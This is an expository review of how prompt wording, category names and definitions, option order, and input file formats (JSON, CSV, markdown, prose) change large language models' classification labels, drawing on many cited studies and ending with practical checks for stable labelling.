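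Step-by-step reasoning did not reliably make up for the lack of a codebook. With only the one-line instruction, it raised GPT 5.4's accuracy in the coordination games by 19.7 points, compared with 31.4 points from adding the codebook. In the voting game it lowered accuracy by 11.5 points, perhaps because the model came up with its own scale. Once the codebook was in the prompt, reasoning changed GPT 5.4's results by at most 1.2 points on any of the three tasks, although the smaller models still gained 6.5 to 9.4 points on promises.

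Classifying promises is an exception to the paper's general advice. GPT 5.4 reached 82.7 percent with a one-line prompt and reasoning, but only 73.0 percent when the codebook was added. A longer prompt can therefore hurt even a large model's performance, so a short prompt is worth testing first when the concept is familiar.

Çelebi and Penczynski acknowledge that their null result for layout comes from favourable conditions. The games are narrow, the vocabulary is small, and the codebooks use formal theory to define categories. Excluding messages on which the coders disagreed also removes many borderline cases, where a small shift in probability is most likely to reverse a label. News comments are more varied, and a moderator can't exclude those that people would disagree about.

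### Labels that switch while accuracy stays the same

Accuracy can stay constant while individual labels change. Suppose a new layout makes a classifier mislabel 50 comments it had labeled correctly, and correctly label 50 it had mislabeled. Its accuracy is the same, but 100 comments have new labels. The test Çelebi and Penczynski used measures the imbalance between these two groups, so it doesn't detect changes when the groups are equal in size.

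Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, measured how much variation such averages hide. His measure compares the gap between the best and worst template overall with the average gap for single texts:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\max_l \bar{s}_l - \min_l \bar{s}_l}{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(\max_l s_{j,l} - \min_l s_{j,l}\right)}$$

Here *s*<sub>j,l</sub> is the score for text *j* under template *l*, *m* is the number of texts, and *s̄*<sub>l</sub> is the average score of template *l* over all texts. Suppose a model classifies only the first 50 of 100 comments correctly with one template and only the last 50 correctly with another. Accuracy is 50 percent with both, so the numerator is 0. Every comment is right under one template and wrong under the other, so the denominator is 1 and *ρ* is 1. If the same template were better on every comment whose score changed, *ρ* would be 0.

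Across eleven datasets and four open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, *ρ* averaged 54 percent. More than half of the variation for single texts therefore came from particular combinations of template and text, and choosing the best template would not remove it. On WiC, where the model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, *ρ* was above 70 percent. On HellaSwag, a sentence-completion task, it was only 15 percent because a few templates were bad for nearly every text.

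Part of that 54 percent is probably guessing. When a model has low confidence in its label for a text, almost any change to the prompt may switch that label, and using up to fifteen templates makes a switch more likely. These switches are just as much of a problem for a person whose comment is removed because of one. They also matter in research if they are more common for some topics or groups of speakers than for others.

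### Why equivalent prompts give different probabilities

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a mathematical account. A model turns each prompt into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, and computes the next token's probability from that. Let *h*<sub>0</sub> and *h*<sub>1</sub> be the representations of two prompts with the same meaning, and *y* the token of interest. If the representations are close together, then approximately

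$$\left|\log p(y \mid h_1) - \log p(y \mid h_0)\right| \le \left\lVert \nabla_h \log p(y \mid h_0) \right\rVert \cdot \left\lVert h_1 - h_0 \right\rVert$$

The first factor on the right is how steeply the log-probability changes near the first prompt, and the second is the distance between the prompts. If their product is small, the log-probabilities have to be close. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last, so the bound became too loose to guarantee similar outputs. Liu and Chu contrast this with an image classifier, whose layers mostly moved pictures of the same class closer together.

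The comparison with the image classifier is weak. That network's representations were all scaled to length one, so two of them can never be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 must come from unscaled representations, which may just get larger from layer to layer. A loose bound also allows a large difference but doesn't cause one. Forcing the two representations to be equal at a chosen layer consistently reduced sensitivity, which is better evidence.

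They combined twelve templates with 500 questions from each dataset and measured the next token's score, which a model converts into a probability. In all but two of the eleven small models, the template explained more of the variation in this score than the question did. A classifier's label, however, depends on the difference between scores. If a template raises the score for "toxic" from 2 to 7 and the score for "harmless" from 1 to 6, the label stays the same. The result therefore shows that templates strongly influence the scores, but not how often they change a decision.

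### Averaging, voting and training

One remedy is to ask the same question in several formats and average the label probabilities. For *N* templates *f*<sub>1</sub> to *f*<sub>N</sub>, the chosen label is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p(y \mid x, f_i)$$

*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compared averaging predictions across prompt formats with other remedies on eight open models and 52 tasks, with two solved examples in each prompt. Averaging significantly reduced the spread in accuracy across formats for four of the eight models, but it also lowered accuracy, because a single bad format could distort the average. Suppose three templates give "toxic" probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.95. The average is about 0.62, so the label is "toxic", although two of the three templates gave "not toxic" the higher probability.

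A majority vote across templates avoids this problem and needs only the labels the model writes, so it also works with closed models. On ten tasks, voting reduced the average spread from 3.2 to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek V3, a large open model, while accuracy stayed practically the same. Voting requires one call per template, so labelling 1.25 million comments with five templates takes 6.25 million calls. It also doesn't correct errors caused by cues inside the text. If the word "you" makes a friendly comment look toxic under every template, the majority label will still be toxic.

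Calibration by batch averages, which corrects label probabilities, did better than averaging over templates and reduced the spread for six of the eight models. But its performance fell most when Seleznyov and colleagues made one category account for 90 percent of the texts, which confirms the worry about using it for rare categories such as toxic comments.

Training models on varied formats did little to stabilize their accuracy. Seleznyov and colleagues fine-tuned models on texts that appeared in several formats, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. Accuracy rose because the models now had labelled examples of the tasks, but its spread across formats fell significantly for only one of eight models and rose for another. When the training data came from a different source, which is closer to the situation of someone without labelled examples, accuracy fell below that of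 models that had not been fine-tuned.

Sadrieh looked for the reason in the training process. He trained his four models on 48 datasets, each with several human-written templates, and tested them on tasks not used in training. During training, each template produces a gradient, a list of small changes to the model's parameters that would improve its answers under that template. In Llama 3.2 1B, the gradients from at least two templates pointed in opposite directions for 57 percent of the parameters, and averaging the gradients reduced their size by about a fifth. Sadrieh's method finds the stronger direction for each parameter and averages only the gradients that agree with it.

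For the two small models, this roughly halved the variation between templates on single texts. It brought no such advantage for the two 8B models, which Sadrieh trained with LoRA and which were already more stable under every method. Shuffling all templates together gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models but did not make them more consistent. A consistent answer can also be wrong. Sadrieh examined six difficult test questions by hand, and the merged model gave the same answer under all templates on four of them, but one of those four answers was wrong.

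Classification is not yet prompt-agnostic. Even in the most stable group of runs, those with Llama 3.1 8B, the gap between the best and worst template was about a third of average performance. A user who wants stable labels today will probably gain more from a larger model, a fuller prompt and perhaps a vote over three or five templates than from retraining a small model.

### How far sensitivity has shrunk

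The spread between formats has clearly declined for large models, although the studies aren't exactly comparable. GPT-3.5's average spread in 2023 was 11 points over 320 formats, and GPT-4.1's in 2025 was 3.2 points over far fewer formats and tasks. Some of that difference comes from the smaller number of formats. But Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B had spreads of 16.1 and 19.0 points on the same ten tasks as GPT-4.1, so model size or quality clearly matters. The two large models still had spreads of 8 to 10 points on some tasks.

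Part of the remaining format sensitivity in small models comes from how their answers are read. Seleznyov and colleagues found that Gemma 2 9B's results varied about ten times as much across formats when a program checked its written answer for an exact match with the label as when they ranked the labels by probability. Exact matching counts a correct answer in unexpected wording as a mistake, and changing the format can change the wording. Hua and colleagues had found written answers to be very stable, but they used a second model to interpret them.

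There is no longer much reason to spend time on bullets, headings or an invented role when prompting GPT 5.4 with a full codebook. They may still be worth the time with small open models or one-line instructions. Many real classifiers fall between these cases. For example, Yue and Vance's toxicity prompt describes its four answers only briefly.

Çelebi and Penczynski suggest that if rewording a prompt doesn't change the results, the prompt probably contains enough information. Unstable results are a good reason to look for something missing, but their data show that stable results are weaker evidence that the prompt is complete. With GPT 5.4-nano, only one layout change in twelve had a significant effect, both with the one-line instruction and with the codebook, yet the one-line instruction was 16 to 18 points less accurate on the strategic tasks. A more informative check is to run a few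 hundred texts through three layouts, count how many get different labels, and read those texts. If most are comments that people would also disagree about, the category needs a clearer definition, which changing the layout won't provide.

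## Naming and defining the categories

A prompt can identify a category by its label name alone or add a written definition. When a model is given both and classifies a news story as "protest", it may have applied the definition or relied on its own associations with the word. Both usually lead to the same label, so researchers can't tell from accuracy which one the model used. The labels can differ when researchers use a familiar word in a special sense. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) compares two projects that count protests. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which covers the United States, includes rallies in support of a person or an issue. CAMEO, a coding scheme for political events, excludes them. A model that relies on the word alone will treat these rallies the same way for both projects, so it will mislabel them for one.

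### Changing the names and keeping the definitions

Halterman and Keith built behavioural tests, which alter a prompt in a controlled way and check whether the labels respond as they should. They ran the tests on four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using the codebook of BFRS, a dataset on political violence in Pakistan whose twelve categories include riot and assassination.

The definition-recovery test gives the model the whole codebook, then one of the codebook's definitions, word for word, as the text to classify. The model only has to find the matching passage and return its label. Three of the four models did this well. The researchers dropped the fourth, OLMo-7B, because it did so poorly overall.

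The generic-label test replaces the category names with labels like "LABEL_1". The swapped-label test keeps the real names but attaches each to another category's definition. In both tests, the correct answer is the label now paired with the definition that fits the text. Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the two models that went on to these tests, did worse in both than with the original codebook. So they could find a definition when it was quoted to them, but relied partly on the category names when applying it to a news report. The drop with generic labels is weaker evidence of this than it looks, because a name like "riot" also carries information that a one-sentence definition may leave out.

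Another test adds an arbitrary rule that a category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant, and inserts a sentence about elephants into the document. The model should drop the label only when both the rule and the sentence are present. Both models did poorly, but they had to be right in all four combinations of rule and document, so their ordinary mistakes also lowered their scores.

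Individual errors also suggest that the model relies more on category names than on definitions. Mistral-7B labelled a CCC story "rally" when that word appeared in its first sentence, although the event fitted the codebook's definition of a demonstration. It also labelled a manifesto sentence about school funding "welfare", although the codebook excludes education from that category. Halterman and Keith cut the BFRS codebook down to names and short definitions, and the model's score improved when they then removed the definitions.

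### Attaching the definition of "rally" to "march"

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, turned the swapped-label test into a larger experiment. A codebook pairs each label name *ℓ*<sub>j</sub> with a definition *d*<sub>j</sub>. They kept every definition intact, including its clarifications and examples, and moved it to a different name:

$$(\ell_j, d_j) \;\rightarrow\; (\ell_{\pi(j)}, d_j), \qquad \pi(j) \neq j \text{ for every } j$$

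Suppose a codebook defines a rally as a gathering in support of a person or policy. The rearranged codebook puts this definition under "march" and moves the definition of a march to a third name. The model then reads that three hundred people stood outside city hall to support a new bus plan. The right label is now "march", even though nobody marched. An answer of "march" follows the supplied definition, "rally" follows the original mapping, and "demonstration" matches neither.

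The researchers did this with ten rearrangements and 1,000 documents from each of three datasets: CCC, BFRS and Manifesto (sentences from party platforms, sorted by policy). The table gives the average percentage of Mistral-7B's answers.

| Dataset | Followed the definition | Kept the original mapping | Other valid label | No valid label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCC (8 categories) | 10.8 | 55.8 | 32.4 | 1.1 |
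| BFRS (12 categories) | 12.9 | 20.9 | 65.3 | 0.9 |
| Manifesto (49 categories) | 3.2 | 30.3 | 57.9 | 8.6 |

Even the low figures for following the definition overstate how often the model did so, because a wrong answer sometimes matches the reassigned label by accident. If the 43 percent of CCC answers that were valid but not the original label had been spread evenly across the seven other names, about 6 percent of all CCC answers would have matched the definition by chance. The same calculation gives about 7 percent for BFRS and 1 percent for Manifesto.

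The rearranged definitions still affected Mistral-7B's answers. Given only the names, it reached an F1 of about 0.44 on BFRS, and with the rearranged definitions it chose the original label for only 21 percent of reports. F1 and this percentage are different measures, but the gap is large. The contradictory definitions seem to have disrupted the model's answers without making it follow them. The disruption was much smaller on CCC, where names like "rally" and "march" are informative.

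Fine-tuning on human-labelled examples strengthened the original mapping. Mishra and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B separately on each dataset and repeated the test. Agreement with the original labels rose in all six cases, by 4.6 to 29.4 percentage points. Agreement with the supplied definitions fell on CCC for both models and rose reliably only for Llama on Manifesto, by 2 points. This is as expected, because the training labels all followed the original mapping. A fine-tuned model can therefore score better on the usual test and be no more responsive to a revised codebook.

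### Whether the usual meaning should win

When a codebook puts the definition of a rally under "march", keeping the usual meaning of "march" may be sensible. A human coder would suspect a copying error, and anyone who later read the data would take "march" to mean a march. An answer that keeps the original mapping therefore doesn't prove that the model failed to understand the definition. Mishra and colleagues present their rearrangements as a diagnostic test, not as a codebook anyone would use.

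A category's name can strongly influence a model's answer even when the definition has changed. In one experiment, researchers exchanged the definitions of two CCC categories, "protest" and "rally", and added solved examples that still had the old labels. Scored against the exchanged definitions, Mistral-7B had an F1 of 0.22. Replacing the category names with neutral identifiers raised its F1 to 0.48 and that of Llama 3.3 70B from 0.28 to 0.45. On BFRS, the names made little difference. The name would probably have a similar but weaker effect if a codebook defined "protest" in an unusual but reasonable way.

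Larger models may adapt better to changed definitions, but the evidence is limited. When every definition was moved to a different label, Llama 3.3 70B followed the supplied definition for 24.5 percent of the documents in both CCC and BFRS and for none in Manifesto. It kept the original mapping about half the time in all three. This test used only 200 documents and one rearrangement. The model did better when only "assassination" and "terrorism", which cover about half of the BFRS reports, were swapped. Its F1 was 0.55, compared with 0.71 with the intact codebook. A model that ignored the swap could have done well only on the other half of the reports, so the 70B model probably followed the swap fairly often. Mistral-7B fell from 0.55 to 0.26, which is about the score a model would get by ignoring the swap.

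### Why detailed codebooks still help

These results seem to conflict with the large gains that Çelebi and Penczynski got from full codebooks. The difference may be that "march" has an everyday meaning that could compete with the definition, while a technical term like "level 2" does not.

In Mishra and colleagues' data, adding the intact codebook to the label names raised Mistral-7B's F1 on BFRS by 0.10, but the model rarely followed the same definitions when they were moved to other labels. On CCC, the intact codebook made no significant difference. Apparently, definitions help when they clarify a vague or technical name and add little when the name is already clear, and models mostly follow the name when the two conflict.

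The models also differ in size, and GPT 5.4 is far more capable than any model in the swapped-label tests. But size can't fully explain the difference, because Qwen 3.5 9B, which is much newer than Mistral-7B but only slightly larger, also gained a great deal from the codebooks on the strategic tasks. Running Mishra and colleagues' rearrangements on current large models would show how much of the resistance to new definitions remains.

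### Moving the boundary of a familiar category

Codebooks more often define a familiar category unusually broadly or narrowly than swap the meanings of two words. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) tested nine models on five datasets that define toxicity differently. One definition, from a Twitter dataset, covers only hatred of groups identified by attributes such as race or religion, so an ordinary insult doesn't count. Another, from gaming chat, includes sarcasm and veiled insults. The researchers first named the category without defining it. They then added the dataset's own definition, four solved examples, or both. In other runs, they added a definition from elsewhere.

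Narrow borrowed definitions, which required an attack on a group, lowered the share of texts the models flagged by 7 to 12 percentage points, and broad ones raised it by 9 to 13. The models' stated confidence hardly changed, averaging 85 to 91 percent under every definition, so users can't tell from it that they have supplied the wrong one.

Individual errors were much harder to correct. On average, the added definitions and examples corrected only 34.8 percent of the mistakes made with the bare category name, and 20.8 percent of those made with a stated confidence above 90 percent. The paper's error counts suggest that the overall average includes the borrowed definitions, which would make it a poor measure of what good instructions can do. But the correct definition alone did no better, correcting about a third of the original errors. It changed 11.3 percent of labels and raised average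 accuracy from 80.3 to 82.0 percent. With only two labels, every change either corrects an error or creates one, so about 6.5 percent of texts became right and 4.8 percent became wrong.

A model can thus become stricter or more lenient about toxicity overall and still misclassify most of the comments it got wrong before. Some of those comments may be impossible to classify correctly from a definition. The datasets include single words from games, such as "noob", whose toxicity depends on a conversation the model wasn't given. Some gold labels may also be wrong, which no instruction can correct.

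One definition, borrowed from a dataset of Fox News comments, averaged 82.6 percent accuracy, slightly above the 82.0 percent for the datasets' own definitions. Written definitions evidently don't always describe what the human raters did.

### Names, dictionary definitions and definitions fitted to the data

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* distinguishes what a category name ordinarily means from how the labellers used it. RVL-CDIP, a collection of scanned documents from the tobacco industry, came without category definitions. To audit it, the researchers read 1,000 documents from each of the sixteen categories and recorded what they found. "Budget" included cheques and requests for campaign contributions, and "resume" included business cards.

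They then gave four models one of three prompts: the category names alone, generic dictionary-style definitions, or definitions fitted to the collection. They also tried the prompts on about a thousand documents in the same categories from other sources. The table gives the percentage each model labelled correctly.

| Model | Tobacco: names | Tobacco: dictionary | Tobacco: fitted | Other sources: names | Other sources: dictionary | Other sources: fitted |
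|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.6 | 67.8 | 73.8 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 88.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 64.6 | 64.8 | 70.6 | 84.3 | 82.3 | 83.2 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 62.3 | 58.6 | 63.6 | 85.4 | 81.8 | 81.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 57.0 | 55.1 | 54.6 | 78.2 | 68.3 | 76.4 |

Dictionary definitions never helped much, presumably because the models already knew what an invoice is, and they lowered Mistral's accuracy on the documents from other sources by almost 10 points. The fitted definitions added about 6 points for two models on the tobacco documents because they showed where those labellers had filed items such as cheques, which no one could infer from the category name "budget". The benefit did not carry over to the other documents, where Qwen lost 3.8 points.

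The fitted definitions came from labelled documents, so they bring some of the information in the gold labels into the prompt. Someone who starts with no labels can't write them. The gain is also a gain in agreement with the original labellers, and the audit found errors in about 10.5 percent of their labels. Still, a user who needs to reproduce an existing classification will learn more from reading a few dozen documents in each category than from looking up the category names.

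### The order and lettering of the options

The order in which a prompt lists its categories can affect the labels, even though it is unrelated to the text being classified. Halterman and Keith compared each model's labels under the original BFRS codebook with its labels after they reversed or shuffled the categories. All four models were sensitive to the order, including the three that had easily recovered the definitions.

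Asking about one category at a time avoids the problem, but it was no more accurate in their preliminary trials and takes many more calls. It also prevents the model from comparing categories. For example, BFRS has a separate category for assassinations by drone, but a model that sees only the definition of "assassination" may reasonably classify a drone strike as an assassination.

If a prompt has to use lettered options even though they reduce accuracy, running a sample with the list reversed will show which labels depend on position.

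### Choosing names and writing definitions

A label name is safest when its ordinary meaning matches the category. In *Long Live Fine-Tuning*, Lee, Tian and colleagues (2026) sorted Reddit comments about three false claims into those that expressed belief in the claim, those that corrected it and the rest. For the claim that one couple owns almost all of California's water, the human annotators counted angry comments about billionaires as belief. The general label name for this category was "spreads misinformation", which describes such comments poorly. When the researchers used names suited to the topic, including "outrage" and "endorse", Claude Sonnet 4.6's F1, averaged over the three categories, rose by 0.28, reaching 0.65.

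Part of that gain may have other causes, since the new set had six names instead of three and the researchers chose them after studying the annotated comments. On a claim about Donald Trump and bleach, similar changes brought no significant gain. New names can also make results worse. With the topic-specific set for the water claim, Llama 3 70B scored only 0.09 on belief. Two or three sets of names are worth testing on a labelled sample before choosing one.

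Researchers can check how a model understands a category, without labelled texts, by asking it to explain the category in its own words. Casanova and colleagues asked each model what makes content toxic, then measured how close its explanation was to each dataset's definition. Models with closer explanations tended to be more accurate on that dataset (a correlation of 0.41 after accounting for differences between datasets). This correlation is too weak to guide the choice of model, but reading the explanation will often reveal a mismatch with the codebook. If a model defines "rally" as any large political gathering but the codebook includes only supportive ones, "gathering in support" is a better name. A neutral code such as "LABEL_1" is a last resort for misleading names, because it also removes any useful information in the name.

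The definition should then cover what the name leaves open. *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) compares four codebooks, which differ on whether a protest can be violent, take place online or consist of one person. A report that angry youths smashed shop windows would count as a protest under some of them but not others. Human coders would ask about such cases, whereas a model given only the word "protest" returns a plausible label for every text. Halterman and Keith suggest testing whether the definition is complete by having two experts apply the codebook separately. If the experts don't agree almost perfectly, the definition still has gaps, which a more accurate model won't fill.

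The format of the rules can also matter, at least for small models. In their earlier study, Halterman and Keith rewrote each codebook so that every category had its name, a one-sentence definition, clarifications, exclusions and, where available, examples, under fixed headings. This raised Mistral-7B's F1 from 0.44 to 0.53 on BFRS and from 0.51 to 0.65 on CCC, but made almost no difference on the manifestos.

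Exclusions are worth testing separately because they are where a category's definition most often departs from the ordinary meaning of its name. If the definition of "welfare" excludes education, a few sentences about school funding will show whether the model applies that rule. If the model still labels them "welfare", renaming the category "welfare other than education" may work better than repeating the rule.

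## Changing the file format or layout of the text

After writing the prompt and defining the categories, a user still has to choose a layout for the text to be classified. A news comment is usually a sentence or two, but people also classify records with many fields, such as loan applications or reports of cyberattacks. Çelebi and Penczynski varied the layout of the instructions, whereas this section covers changes to the layout of the record while the instructions stay the same. Verse lines and quotation marks differ from these changes because they give the reader information about the text.

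### One record in three layouts

Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025), in *Accept or Deny?*, asked language models to decide on loan applications and gave them each application in several layouts. One of their examples, slightly adapted, reads like this as prose:

*A 32-year-old woman is applying for a 48-month loan for education.*

As a bulleted list:

- Age: 32
- Sex: female
- Loan duration: 48 months
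- Purpose: education

And as JSON:

`{"age": 32, "sex": "female", "loan_duration_months": 48, "purpose": "education"}`

JSON's extra punctuation adds few tokens to one short record, but JSON also repeats every field name in every entry, so a long history of payments or prescriptions grows quickly. YAML replaces most of the punctuation with indentation but repeats the names too. *ONTO* (2026) found that YAML used only 1 to 6 percent fewer tokens than JSON, while *JTON* (2026) reports that it used 20 to 80 percent more. The two papers probably compared YAML with JSON that had different amounts of white space, so counting tokens is safer than relying on the format's name.

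The format also changes the distance between each name and its value. In the list and in JSON, the value directly follows the name. CSV (comma-separated values) puts all the names in the first line and the values below. With twenty columns and one row, nineteen other names and values separate each name from its own value, and the model has to match them by position.

The layouts also come from different parts of the training data. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) notes that markdown headings and bullets are common in technical documentation and on question-and-answer sites, although the shares are not public. Web services usually exchange data as JSON. A model might do best with the layouts it has seen most, but there is little evidence for this. *Lost in Serialization* (2025) tested JSON and two code-like notations on graph problems because these formats are common in training text. Qwen-7B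 did best with JSON, while the much larger gpt-oss-120B reached about 88 percent with every notation but one.

### The same content in four kinds of file

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Not as Sweet by Another Name*, studied the effect of uploading the same content in different file formats. They tested whole document workflows, in which a company's software reads the file, turns it into input for the model and returns an answer. They used workflows from OpenAI (with GPT-4o), Anthropic (Claude Haiku 4.5), Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash) and Alibaba (Qwen-Long). Each workflow received 1,000 cases as plain text, markdown, JSON and CSV, three times per format, for a total of 48,000 runs.

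Only one of the four tasks is plain classification. In that task, the model uses a Taiwanese bank's records to predict whether a credit card client will default. DiscrimEval, which consists of yes/no decisions about people, is close to plain classification. MedQA consists of multiple-choice questions from medical exams, and Construct consists of records that the researchers assembled from demographic and medical fields.

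To keep the content equal, a program converted each case into a common intermediate form and produced all four files from it without rewording anything. In the CSV files, each key field had its own cell. The instructions were separate from the file and never changed. Two experts checked 20 randomly chosen cases and found the content consistent in all of them. This is good evidence that the content was equal, but it is also compatible with faults in up to about 14 percent of the other cases. The experts compared only the files and did not check the text that each workflow passed to its model.

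The table gives the percentage of cases in which at least two formats led to different decisions or clearly different evidence, averaged over the workflows.

| Task | Changed decision | Changed evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card default | 61.8 | 28.6 |
| DiscrimEval | 15.0 | 35.5 |
| MedQA | 50.4 | 16.4 |
| Construct | 38.2 | 20.0 |
| Average | 41.3 | 25.1 |

For the evidence column, the model listed up to ten facts from the file that supported its decision. A program sorted these into types, such as age or symptom, and counted the evidence as changed if two formats shared less than 30 percent of their types. The decision stayed the same in 36.4 percent of the cases where the evidence changed. The facts the model cited may not be what determined its answer.

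On the credit card task, the share of decisions that changed ranged from 25.5 percent for Anthropic's workflow to 91.6 percent for Google's. One client, a married 50-year-old man, had been inactive for five months and had paid late once. Google's workflow predicted a default with 80 percent confidence when given the markdown file, and cited the late payment and the balance. It predicted no default with 95 percent confidence when given the JSON file, and its evidence now included his age, sex and marital status.

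Some of these changes are due to chance, because the workflows did not always repeat their decisions, even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make a model's output as predictable as possible. On Construct, OpenAI's workflow gave the same decision in all three runs for over 95 percent of the cases in plain text, markdown or JSON, but for only 14 percent in CSV. A case counts as changed if even one of the four formats gives a different answer, so this instability inflates the rates, but it probably doesn't account for most of the changes. When Zhang and colleagues took a majority vote over three runs in each format, the rate of changed decisions on MedQA and Construct fell from about 44 percent by only 7.1 percentage points.

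They measured accuracy only on Construct and MedQA, and no single format was the worst in every case. On Construct, average accuracy was 93.1 percent with plain text and 67.9 percent with CSV. The largest drop was 56 points, for Alibaba's workflow. On MedQA, the same workflow did poorly with JSON instead, and it was 1.6 points more accurate with CSV than with plain text, although a fifth of its decisions differed between those two formats.

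The researchers' main remedy, format routing, converts every incoming file to the format that worked best for that workflow and task in earlier runs. It lowered the rate of changed decisions by 44.2 points, to nearly zero. This was almost bound to happen, because converting every file to the same format leaves no difference between formats to measure. The effect on accuracy is more informative. On Construct, OpenAI's workflow got 69.9 percent of the CSV cases right, and 98.7 percent after routing converted them to markdown. But finding the most accurate format requires labelled cases, and the researchers did not try routing on the credit card task.

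### JSON or readable text for threat reports

It is hard to know what a model receives from an uploaded file. Wang, Kurfalı and Iacovazzi (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs for Threat Level Determination*, avoided this problem by putting the records directly into the prompt. The records were events from MISP, a platform where security teams share information about attacks. Experts had rated each event as a high, medium or low threat. The researchers simplified the original JSON, then made a second version with the same contents under headings and bullets. The prompt briefly defined the three levels and asked for a label in JSON.

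The table shows zero-shot results on 486 events for seven of the ten models. F1 here is the plain average over the three levels.

| Model | Accuracy, JSON | Accuracy, text | F1, JSON | F1, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "low" | 68.3 | 68.3 | 0.271 | 0.271 |
| Command-R+ (111B) | 20.8 | 31.7 | 0.207 | 0.313 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.9 | 31.5 | 0.228 | 0.277 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23.7 | 26.5 | 0.240 | 0.267 |
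| gpt-oss-20b | 13.8 | 19.2 | 0.130 | 0.190 |
| Qwen3 4B | 17.7 | 18.5 | 0.178 | 0.191 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.0 | 23.0 | 0.019 | 0.243 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.5 | 9.5 | 0.003 | 0.059 |

All ten models did better with the readable text, but all still scored below random guessing, which would get a third of the events right. This was largely because they rated minor events as medium or high threats.

Gemma's large gains probably have little to do with understanding the events. A model that always answered "high" would be right 9.7 percent of the time, so an accuracy of 0.5 or 3.0 percent suggests that most replies contained no valid label. Wang and colleagues also suspect that the text version reduced formatting errors. The six models from other families gained between 1 and 11 points of accuracy. Fine-tuning taught the models to return only the label, and afterward the two Llama models and Command-R+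 still had an F1 about 0.03 to 0.04 higher with text. This difference may be closer to the effect of format on how well a model reads the record, at least for models trained on the task.

It is unclear whether shorter input explains the difference. Most of the simplified JSON events had around 5,000 tokens, while most of the text versions had between a few hundred and a few thousand. Wang and colleagues expected compact text to help, but they changed length and layout together. Removing the optional white space from the JSON, or padding the text versions to the length of the JSON, would help separate the two effects. Truncation probably doesn't explain the difference, because they left out events whose JSON exceeded about 6,500 tokens.

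### Lost content, cut-off input and format itself

Two formats can produce different results because conversion loses content before the model reads the text. *JTON* notes that CSV cannot represent nested data or distinguish an empty cell from a value explicitly marked as missing. In a credit record, an empty cell under "late payments" could mean none or unknown. On MedQA, OpenAI's workflow was 52 points less accurate with CSV than with plain text. A drop that large could be explained by part of the question never reaching the model, but Zhang and colleagues leave separating the effects of parsing and layout to future work.

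Truncation is a second cause. If a program cuts its input at 8,000 tokens, a record that takes 10,000 tokens in JSON loses its last fifth, while a 6,000-token text version fits. The model then gets less information from the JSON version, as it would from any other layout of that length.

Changing the format while keeping the full content tends to have a modest effect in the better-controlled comparisons. Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Even Need More Data?*, ranked five ways of presenting table rows for zero-shot classification on 32 datasets. Three of these kept the column names, as feature-value pairs, markdown or HTML, and their average ranks differed by only about half a place for both GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-14B. Replacing the column names with placeholders, which removes content, worsened the average rank by between 0.4 and 1.6 places. The researchers conclude that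 format matters less than real column names and a description of the task.

More natural wording does not reliably improve results either. Azime and colleagues expected prose to help, and it gave Llama 3 70B its best result on Ghanaian loans, but the advantage did not hold across models and countries. In a test on database queries, which is not classification, *Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems* (2026) found no significant overall difference between YAML, markdown, JSON and a compact notation called TOON. Accuracy ranged from 72.3 to 75.4 percent across the formats, but the gap between formats depended on the model. It was 1.8 points for GPT-5.2 and 12.2 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Unusual arrangements of words on the page are an exception to these modest effects and can lower classification accuracy considerably, as Li, Wang and colleagues found in *Vulnerability of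 LLMs to Vertically Aligned Text Manipulations* (2025).

Changing the format of a text can also change other things that affect performance, as a study of patient records shows. Pator (2026), in *Serialisation Strategy Matters*, asked models to list each patient's current medications, which is extraction rather than classification. Mistral-7B's F1 was 0.72 with JSON, 0.88 with a markdown table and 0.91 with a narrative. The narrative put the current drugs first, under a heading that called them currently active, so part of the task was already done. The table had no such heading, so the heading can't explain why the table scored higher than JSON. Length may explain some of that difference, since the JSON prompts for 13 of the 200 patients were longer than Mistral was built to handle. Those patients can account for at most 0.065 of the 0.15 difference between the table and JSON.

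Pator also reports that the ranking reversed for Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 0.996 with JSON and 0.985 with the narrative. The reversal was not statistically significant, and it arose because the program could not read three of the model's replies to the narrative. The model got the other 197 patients exactly right with the narrative, compared with 196 with JSON.

### Choosing one rendering and checking it

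For records with named fields, a reasonable starting point is one line per field, with the real field name, pasted into the prompt instead of uploaded. Readable text did at least as well as JSON or CSV in most of the classification-like tests above, and it is easy to inspect. With a large model and short records, JSON will often do just as well. Whatever the choice, a few checks will catch most problems:

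1. Save the exact text that reaches the model for a few dozen records and turn it back into fields. Any value that does not survive the round trip is lost content. Empty cells and nested entries deserve a close look.
2. Count the tokens of the longest records, including the instructions. If some exceed the limit, shorten them by a fixed rule before conversion, so that every rendering contains the same facts. Wang and colleagues replaced long cryptographic codes with placeholders, which saved tokens at little cost.
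3. Run two or three hundred records in the chosen rendering and in one or two others, keeping the fields in the same order. Run the chosen rendering twice. If 4 percent of the labels change between identical runs and 11 percent change between formats, roughly 7 points are due to the format.
4. Compare the labels record by record. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, a tool that produces such variants automatically, describes a small change of wording that left average accuracy on science questions almost the same while about fifty answers changed for each model.
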